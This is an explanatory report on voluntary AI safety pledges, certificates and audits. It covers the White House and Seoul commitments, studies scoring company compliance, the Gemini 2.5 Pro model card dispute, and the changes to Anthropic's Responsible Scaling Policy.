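# Voluntary certification and signed pledges for advanced AI projects: what they can and cannot guarantee

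## What pledges, codes and certificates promise

Companies that build advanced AI use voluntary commitments to show the public that they act safely. A company can sign a pledge, join a code of conduct or obtain a certificate, usually without being legally required to. These look much alike in a press release, but they differ in what they cover and who vouches for them. When a chief executive signs a promise that the company will test every new model for dangerous abilities before release, only the company vouches for it. An outside body can check the company's records and certify that the tests on one particular model already took place. That certificate would not show whether the tests were demanding, whether the results were alarming, or whether the company will test its next model.

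Most of the AI commitments come from frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Chemical makers, nuclear plant operators and clothing brands used pledges, codes and certificates earlier, so they have longer track records.

### Pledges and covenants

A pledge is a public promise by a company or a person to do or not do something. It is not legally binding unless its text or a statute makes it so. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 were pledges, as was the agreement that Amazon, Google, Samsung and others reached at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Fortune (2024) noted that the Seoul agreement had no legal weight and did not bind competitors that had not taken part.

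The Seoul signatories also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are policies stating which model capabilities a developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. According to Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* (2024), each company had to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and promise not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Outsiders can check more in such a framework than in a one-line promise, but the company still sets the thresholds.

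A builder covenant is a pledge that several builders of AI sign together, each taking on the same duties towards the others or towards the public. The term is a description, not an established legal category. Lawyers use "covenant" for several things. Justia's online legal dictionary entry, *covenant*, covers a formal promise within an agreement, a whole contract, an assurance in a property deed and an old type of lawsuit over a sealed contract. Political theorists use the word more loosely. Daniel Elazar's 1980 definition, available in the University of Szeged's *Definition of covenant*, describes a morally informed pact between independent parties of roughly equal standing, who exchange promises before a higher authority.

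*Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, from the Italian research foundation FEEM, lists "covenant" alongside charters, codes, accords and negotiated agreements as labels used in environmental policy. It sorts them into three groups by who makes them: polluters acting alone, industry bargaining with public authorities, or an agency that sets up a scheme for firms to join. The OECD uses the same three groups.

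The label therefore doesn't show whether an agreement can be enforced, so one has to read the terms. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord fits Elazar's sense of a covenant quite well, with a president as the higher authority, but it fits the contractual sense badly because it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* points out. A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted earlier that month called for what amounts to a more demanding covenant, a framework for the pace of AI development that all the frontier laboratories would negotiate jointly and that third parties could verify.

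### Codes, certificates and audits

A code of conduct is a written set of practices that the members of a group agree to follow. It tends to be longer and more permanent than a pledge, and an organisation such as a trade association or public authority normally maintains the text and decides who belongs. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checking things against standards, distinguishes the "members" of a scheme, who take part in drafting or approving its rules, from "participants", who only operate under them. Firms in an industry code may well be members in this sense, answering to rules they helped to write.

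A certificate is a statement by a body other than the developer that a product, process, person or organisation met a named standard at a given time. In ISO/IEC terminology, a company that attests to its own conformity issues a declaration, and only an independent third party can issue a certification. Hiring an outside consultant does not turn a declaration into a certification, because work that the company controls counts as its own.

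Other sources use "certification" less consistently. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses "self-certification" for a company certifying itself, and warns of the conflict of interest. *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017), a notice from the IAF, which was then the international forum for accreditation, rejects the term. It counts a management system as certified only if an independent, accredited body has assessed it and issued the certificate.

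Accreditation is the approval of certifiers or auditors by a higher body that assesses their competence and impartiality. It is voluntary, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) tells buyers that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so when a company advertises itself as "ISO certified", a careful customer will want to know who certified it.

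A certificate rests on an audit, in which an auditor gathers evidence about a company's claims or practices and compares it with a standard. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, calls an audit internal if the auditor belongs to the organisation and external otherwise. A corporate internal audit team works for the company but reports to the board of directors and is independent of senior management. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say that external audits of frontier developers also require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Without that access, an auditor can do little more than test the public product as anyone else could.

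In a full certification scheme, the developer applies, an assessor carries out the audit, and a certifier, sometimes the same firm, decides whether the findings justify a certificate. An accreditation body vets the certifier beforehand. Customers, insurers or regulators read the result. A certificate gives them assurance, but ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee.

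### What a certificate covers

A certificate at an AI company can apply to a person, the company's management, a single model, or a claim about a model.

An engineer's certificate in model testing shows that she passed an examination and knows the subject, but not whether her employer would delay a launch on her advice. A management certificate, such as one under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company organises its AI work, and a company with orderly procedures can still train a dangerous model. A certificate for a model would rest on tests of that model against set criteria. A certificate for a claim is narrower still. It might confirm that a company ran certain tests on one version of a model in March and that the model scored below the company's threshold, which can be true even if the tests are worthless.

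ISO/IEC distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about something that has already happened is true, from validation, which confirms only that a claim about a future use is plausible. On the day of the signing, an auditor therefore cannot verify the chief executive's promise to test, but a year later the auditor can verify whether the company kept it.

A certificate for one of the four does not carry over to another, because each rests on different evidence. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole system or organisation from one part of it. They worry most about people treating a good result for a model as a good result for the company. They argue that risk comes from software, computing hardware and governance in combination, and that a model the company never releases can still do harm from inside the company.

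A management certificate can be indirect evidence about results. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which found that certification correlated with real environmental practices inside firms, and that those practices correlated with better environmental performance. But these correlations may arise because better-run firms are more likely to apply.

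Certificates for models also go out of date quickly. Developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users change what they do with it. Brundage and colleagues think that a conclusion accurate on the day of the audit can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. For example, a certifier might test a text-only model and find that it cannot break into a computer network. If the developer retrained the model a month later and let it run programs, the certificate would still describe the old version correctly, but customers would be using the new one.

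A model's risk assessment can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out that people may discover new facts about a released model, or new techniques for getting more out of it. They want developers to repeat the risk assessment when that happens.

Certificates can go out of date, so certifiers keep them valid through repeated checks, which the ISO/IEC vocabulary calls "surveillance". The issuing body can suspend or withdraw a certificate when the holder no longer meets the requirements. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a faster process called "live certification", in which a certificate automatically drops to a lower status or goes to review once the assumptions behind it stop holding. They propose periodic in-depth reviews for a company's governance, because it changes more slowly than its models.

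### Five questions for any scheme

Two schemes with the same name can differ a great deal, and five questions bring out most of the differences.

1. What exactly does the company promise? The exceptions can matter as much as the promise. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), for example, included a promise to mark AI-generated audio and video, and exempted the default voices of AI assistants.

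2. Who checks, and with what access? Whether a developer tested a model rigorously before release is what Cihon and colleagues call a "Potemkin attribute", a property that outsiders cannot detect at all without inside information. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, and at the highest the auditor could rule out significant deception. They put the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest level and considered the top two not yet feasible.

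3. Who joins, and who stays out? Audits cost money and time. If only the more careful developers pay for them, Brundage and colleagues warn, those developers fall behind competitors who make similar safety claims for less, and the public remains exposed to the companies that stayed out.

4. What does a breach cost? The sanction may be exposure, expulsion, a fine or the loss of insurance, or there may be none. The research that Cihon and colleagues review suggests that companies adopt a standard in substance, and not just for show, when failing an assessment is expensive.

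5. What do outsiders learn that they did not know before? A scheme can produce a lot of paper and little news. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes an advocacy institute's safety grades for nine AI companies. The graders worked largely from public policies, research, reporting and the companies' own disclosures, plus a survey that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. A useful audit or certificate would have to add facts that such graders could not have collected on their own.

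### Evidence and accountability

The answers bear on both evidence quality and accountability. Evidence quality is whether outsiders now have better grounds to believe the claim, and accountability is whether someone is held responsible for a breach. A scheme can improve one without changing the other.

Suppose a developer pledges to run ten safety tests on every model and lets an auditor inspect its records and publish the findings. The auditor reports that the company ran only eight. Outsiders now have much better evidence of what the company did. But if the pledge names no penalty, no association can expel the company and no customer leaves, then the model stays on sale and the company faces no consequences for skipping two tests.

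If the developer instead promises to forfeit a large sum if it ever skips a test, but judges for itself whether it has, then on paper it would owe money for a breach. Outsiders would be no better able to find out whether all ten tests took place, and the company would have a financial reason to keep quiet about any it skipped.

As in the case of the ten tests, the 2026 Accord calls for outside auditors but has no enforcement mechanism. The News International reports that Congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency rather than to the company's leaders. Under his change, the findings would go to an agency that might act on them.

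Evidence and accountability affect each other. A company can lose customers when its failure is published, which is a kind of sanction. This works only if customers notice, and Cihon and colleagues remark that a scheme may first need publicity so that people know to penalise those who fail.

Strong evidence and stiff penalties together would still not guarantee safety. Cihon and colleagues describe two ways certification can fail. The certificate can be inaccurate because the company does not meet the criteria, which they call symbol-substance decoupling. Or the company can meet every criterion without the criteria achieving their purpose, which they call means-ends decoupling. Better audits help with inaccurate certificates but cannot fix a test that misses the dangerous ability, however honestly the company runs it. The public may not see the difference. Accountants speak of an "expectations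 gap", which Brundage and colleagues define as the difference between what people believe an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the more limited job the auditor took on.

How much voluntary schemes can achieve is disputed. Anderljung and colleagues, a group that included OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, judged in 2023 that voluntary certification might go some way towards making developers follow safety standards. They expected it to fall short without government intervention, and the remedies they considered included licences and a supervisory authority that could identify and punish violations.

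## The White House and Seoul pledges: what the companies signed and did

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House. Ten months later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made a more demanding set of promises to the British and South Korean governments. Neither set carries a penalty for breaking it. Researchers have since compared both sets with what the companies published, so the public record of how the companies followed up is fairly detailed.

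### What the companies promised the White House

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the text of July 2023, commits the companies to:

1. Red-team their models, which means having testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The testers should include outside experts, and they should look at weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems, self-copying and bias.
2. Work toward sharing information about risks with governments and other companies, and join a forum that develops safety standards.
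3. Protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, for example through "bug bounties".
5. Develop watermarks or similar tools, so that people can tell when audio or images come from AI.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limitations and the results of safety tests.
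7. Prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of the White House commitments are much firmer than others. The sixth specifies what a company's report should contain, so readers can check the report for gaps. The second commits companies only to "work toward" sharing information. In the seventh, they "commit generally" to things like protecting children, and it is hard to think of conduct that would clearly break that promise.

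Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", for which the text gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples. The red-teaming and reporting promises therefore did not cover the models people were using at the time. A company some way behind the leaders could also release a new flagship model without having promised a safety report on it.

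In September 2023 the White House changed the scope of the pledges to models more powerful than the signatory's own current best. The pledges then applied to companies behind the frontier too, but a developer could still release a cheaper, slightly weaker model that they didn't cover. The September text also softened some of the wording. Companies had to red-team for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and the promises on testing and information sharing became subject to the companies' contractual obligations.

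A second limit of both versions is that the companies "intend" their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations and said new laws and enforcement would have to follow.

Companies signed the White House pledges in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September. Apple signed in July 2024.

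### The first year

A year after the first signing, the AI policy newsletter Transformer published *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, which drew on independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's assessments of the companies' safety efforts. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly.

His main example was bug bounties. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bounty programmes but excluded jailbreaks, tricks that get around a model's safety rules. In his view, the promise was so vague that programmes with such large gaps arguably still complied.

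He also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the White House text names that danger. Meta replied that it did not test for self-replication specifically, but did test for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to it. Meta's argument is scientifically reasonable, but nobody has the job of deciding whether a related test is good enough to replace the promised one, so a company can make the substitution on its own.

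### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

In the fullest check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories. They turned each of 30 passages from the commitments into a yes-or-no indicator. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the passage described. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024.

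Two members of the research team separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team blames much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments.

OpenAI came top with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. The average was 53.3%, which the paper's abstract gives as 54%. The averages for the eight commitments were much further apart:

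| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The paper is inconsistent about the average score for model-weight security. It is 17% in the abstract, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, but 22.9% in the results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets all three points by default in the detailed scoring sheet on the grounds that it does not build frontier models. If Palantir gets zero instead, the average falls to 17%. Model-weight security is the worst result with either figure, and it matters a lot because a thief with a model's weights can run the model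 without any of the developer's safeguards.

One of the three security indicators is based on the White House text's call for a "robust insider threat detection program", as strong as the protection that a company gives its most valuable trade secrets. To meet the criterion, a company must have such a programme for its AI models or services. The researchers scored companies by looking for public evidence of one.

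Anthropic received the point for insider threat detection because its safety framework mentions an insider risk programme. OpenAI did not, because the researchers found no evidence of one. Meta did not receive it either, because it had only announced that it intended to set up insider threat detection. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce also missed the point because, although they all sell security services of this kind to customers, none had disclosed using them to protect its own models.

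The scoring therefore did not assess whether a programme was "robust". A company could earn the point by mentioning a programme, because outsiders could not judge whether it would catch anyone.

### How much the scores can show

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero in this scoring can mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise and published nothing. Only the sixth commitment obliges companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements private. But each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the researchers argue that the others could reveal more without much harm. That seems right for a bare statement that a programme exists, but it is less clear for details that would help a thief.

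The scoring can also be too generous. Eight of the companies made no audio or image models, and they mostly got full marks on watermarks for that reason. Nvidia's 50% includes four such points. Without those indicators, it would have 11 out of 26, or 42%. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of some abuse.

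A company can also score well for its documents even if its conduct is poor. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming based on what it published about its o1 model. Yet Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had squeezed the internal tests of another model, GPT-4o, into a single week. According to a whistleblower, the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Evidence like this could not affect the scores because it came from the press.

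The two reviews even disagree about OpenAI's bug bounty. Stein-Perlman said it excluded problems with the company's models, whereas the 2025 scoring gave OpenAI both points for rewarding outside reports. The final percentages don't show this disagreement.

Later signatories had less time to produce documents. Apple had only about five months before the cut-off, which partly explains its last place. The July 2023 group averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, but they signed only two months apart, so timing explains much less of that gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to the practices described in the commitments.

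Their figures fit that explanation. Six of the seven companies in the first group belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and those six averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the average for the September group. Signing early does not seem to have raised scores much by itself. The high scorers were large developers that already had safety teams and published long technical reports. This is the problem of self-selection, in which the companies that join a scheme first may be those that least need to change. Forum membership also earned some points directly, since the researchers counted it as evidence of information sharing.

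The scores are therefore a good measure of what companies were willing to disclose publicly by the end of 2024. They are weak evidence about safety, and they cannot show whether the pledge changed companies' behaviour, because no one knows what the companies would have done without it.

### The Seoul commitments

By the Seoul summit in May 2024, there was already some reason to doubt such promises. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

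The Seoul commitments were more specific than the White House ones. The signatories affirmed practices that closely match the eight White House commitments, and also agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

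Each framework had to explain how the company chose its thresholds for intolerable risk and what it would do if a model reached one. The company also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

As written, that is a serious promise, and the White House text contains nothing like it. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them, so a company that set them very high would never have to stop.

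The text gives companies leeway in other ways. They may change their approach as the science develops, if they announce the change and explain why. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They must also explain how outsiders take part in assessing their risks, "if at all", so a company could comply by saying that none do.

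The Seoul signatories were a more international group than the White House ones. Nine of the sixteen had also signed in Washington: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu from China and xAI from the United States. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added more organisations on 7 February 2025. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, the total reached 20 and the newcomers included Nvidia.

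### Who published a framework

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. The best count from around that time is *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework when METR drew up the list: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's was a draft, and the company did not publish a finished version until August 2025. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance but included no framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. METR found nothing from Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. Among the later signatories, 01.AI,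 Minimax and Nvidia had not published a framework.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge did not cause those. Several of the other companies published theirs in the days around the Paris summit, which is some of the best evidence that either pledge changed what companies did. A public deadline and other companies publishing in the same week seem to have prompted developers without frameworks to produce them.

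Publishing a document was only part of what the companies had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, checked whether the documents contained each promised component and concluded that most of the original signatories had fallen short. It named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral. Meta and xAI appear on METR's list of companies that had published, but that list only records which documents existed.

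### Grading the frameworks

By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, so at least eight of the 20 signatories still had no qualifying framework ten months after the deadline. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage risks from AI.

They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups, which ask whether a company:

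- identifies risks, including ones that nobody has noticed yet
- analyses risks and sets measurable limits for them
- treats risks with safeguards that it specifies in advance
- governs the process, with clear responsibilities and independent checks

The researchers gave a score, quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. The four groups appear to count equally, since the best scores in the four average 54%, the same as the researchers' overall figure.

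Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. An imaginary company that adopted the best practices found anywhere among the twelve would score 54%, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling". Companies can't excuse lower scores by saying that nobody knows how to do better yet, because at least one of the twelve had already written down each practice behind the 54%.

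The gap between the ceiling and the median was widest in governance, at 75% versus 20%. Most companies scored nothing for having a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored nothing for internal audit. Both are standard in banks and require no new science. In risk analysis the ceiling was only 39%, perhaps because researchers are still working out how to estimate such risks.

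Some of the weak scores were in areas the Seoul commitments cover. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A footnote to the commitments requires that it be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold, but many thresholds depended on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Several companies measured their risks against those of competitors, so if one lowered its standards, the others could lower theirs and still follow their own frameworks.

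Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker in later versions without a clear justification, although the Seoul signatories had promised to explain such changes publicly. Without an explanation, an outsider comparing two versions of a framework can see that a sentence was removed, but not whether the company removed it because it had learned something or because the commitment was inconvenient.

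There are reasons to be cautious about the low scores. The researchers adapted their criteria from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, and they accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They also drew on a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is one of the graders, so they measured the companies against a standard their own organisation helped to design. Finally, they graded what companies wrote, so a company with careful engineers but poor paperwork would score badly.

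Anthropic's 34% here is consistent with its 80% on the White House commitments. A company could get most of the White House points by showing that it had taken some relevant step, while SaferAI asked for the level of detail one would expect from an airline. A single percentage for a company's safety promises is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of test produced it.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

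The best-known dispute over these pledges concerned Google's delay in publishing a model card, the report in which a developer normally describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without one. It published a short model card in mid-April and a fuller one towards the end of that month. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments.

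Google had said in the spring that it considered the first release "experimental" and would publish documentation with the general release. In reply to the letter, it said that it was meeting its commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks. It also said that outside testers had examined the model, including the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute).

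Both sides could cite the wording. The White House text calls for a report on every significant public release within its scope but gives no deadline for it. The Seoul text requires companies to assess risks before they deploy a model and to be transparent about how they carry out the commitments. The copy in AGORA sets no date for publishing a particular model's results, and it asks companies only to "consider" outside evaluations, as appropriate.

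It is therefore hard to prove that Google broke the letter of its pledge, but it seems clearer that it broke the purpose, because for several weeks the public could use the model but could not read the evidence that it was safe. If calling a model "experimental" is enough to postpone that evidence, any company can do the same. No official body had the authority to rule on the matter, and Google faced bad publicity but no formal sanction.

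### The case for and against such pledges

Supporters first point out that negotiators can agree on a pledge in weeks or months, whereas a law may take years and may never pass. People who spoke to Transformer called the White House commitments a good first step for this reason. They also thought pledges let policymakers see how early versions of a policy work before writing it into law. Wang and colleagues add that a company can use the same voluntary practices in countries with different legal systems, and can design them for purposes other than avoiding lawsuits.

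A pledge also gives the public a standard to hold a company to. Before July 2023, a developer accused of carelessness could reply that it had never agreed to the critic's standard. After the signing, Stein-Perlman could point to the word "self-replicate" in a document that Meta had accepted, and Meta felt the need to answer. The scoring exercises also depend on having a text that the companies accepted.

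The third argument is that pledges serve as drafts for later law, and the record on this is quite good. Stelling and colleagues describe how the European Union and California now build on the frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. Legislators could ask for a document that a dozen companies had already shown they could write.

Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary measures carry no penalties and are often not monitored, so a company can sign, change nothing and still look responsible. Jimmy Pham of The Midas Project worried about companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they had not kept. Such free riding is worse when the public cannot tell which signatories are careful. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that even where companies claimed to have red-teamed thoroughly, outsiders did not know the results or what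 the testers had looked for.

The most serious worry is that a pledge replaces a law. If legislators believe companies have already dealt with a problem, they have less reason to act. This is hard to test because nobody knows what legislators would have passed without the pledges. The people closest to the pledges did not present them as a substitute for law. Tech Monitor quoted Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, who welcomed the Seoul commitments but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Chris Painter of METR wanted "external assessments with teeth".

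On the evidence so far, the pledges did more for disclosure than for accountability. Outsiders learned much about what companies would put in writing, and the Seoul deadline produced frameworks that might not otherwise exist. No one has shown that a signatory suffered more than reputational harm for missing a deadline or weakening a promise. Better drafting would help with part of this. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define success, fit the signatory's actual business, and require a public progress report, perhaps six months after signing. Anthropic already publishes a page listing its commitments and what it has done on them. A progress report would have exposed many of the gaps in 2024 much sooner, but it would not settle who acts on the findings.

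### Where the pledges stood by late 2026

The White House commitments have no expiry date. Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that he did not undo the voluntary commitments. They were meant to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, but it is unclear from the text whose regulation counts. California's law overlaps with the promises on public reporting but has little to do with watermarks or bug bounties, so a company could argue either way about whether its 2023 promises still hold. This has hardly mattered in practice because the government never set up a way to monitor the commitments. The Accord that six companies signed with Trump in September 2026 is a separate pledge.

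The Seoul commitments have had practical effect for longer because their main product, the safety framework, was written into law. A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice must supply a framework to the European authorities, and California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one. The promise to hold back a dangerous model has held up less well. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had the highest-graded framework, dropped its own promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

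California can also fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues caution that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The vague language therefore matters more than it did in 2024. A company whose framework commits it only to "consider" a pause can consider one, decide against it and release the model without breaking its commitment.

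## Promises to pause or slow development

An AI developer gives up more by keeping a promise to stop building than by keeping any other promise. It loses time and revenue, and perhaps its place among the leaders. The Seoul signatories made a version of this promise when they agreed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not contain. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had made a more detailed version, which it withdrew in February 2026.

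### Anthropic's 2023 promise

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic had to put each level's security measures in place before training a model at that level, and take further measures before releasing it.

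If its models got ahead of these measures, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The procedure went roughly like this:

1. Test a model for the next level's abilities whenever its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) has grown fourfold, and also every three months.
2. Set the tests to go off early, while the model is still somewhat short of the dangerous level.
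3. If a test goes off and the next level's security measures are ready, switch them on and continue training.
4. If they are not ready, stop training and find out whether the alarm was false. If it was real, do not resume until the measures are in place.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This was sensible because a company that needs revenue from its next model to cover its current expenses is unlikely to pause.

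The policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic could also amend the policy at any time without any outsider's agreement. Its board had to approve the amendment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission.

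Anthropic soon widened the exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes a footnote that Anthropic added in the policy's second version, of October 2024. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. From then on, the promise to pause was conditional, at least on paper. Yet the opening lines of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and the condition remained in a footnote.

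In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists some shortfalls from the first year. For instance, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Few companies publish such lapses, and these were small, but the same company set the rule, found the breach, judged its seriousness and then relaxed the rule.

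### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits on its own to keep its ASL-3 protections, which it switched on in May 2025. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's undertaking to "strive to advance these recommendations", which is much weaker than a promise to follow them.

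In April, after questions from readers, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it would "remain free to take measures such as pausing" whenever it saw fit. Every company already has that freedom, so the clarification adds no commitment that outsiders could hold Anthropic to.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why the company decided to go ahead with them. The reports also cover models used only internally, if Anthropic decides that they pose significant extra risks. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public, non-binding safety goals. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and the cost is comparable.

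Williams and Freund point out that these reports still depend mostly on Anthropic's own account of itself, because version 3.0 required outside review only in narrow circumstances. In April, Anthropic also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

### The company's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement of version 3.0 that telling whether a model had crossed a threshold was much harder than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous.

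Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act too. But the evidence was ambiguous and did not persuade them, and the American government had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the measures for higher levels might also be impossible for one company to carry out. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which describes its own highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

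The argument that got the most attention concerned competitors. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Williams and Freund report another reason: the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any promise of this type has the same problem if the company that would have to stop also judges whether the threshold has been crossed.

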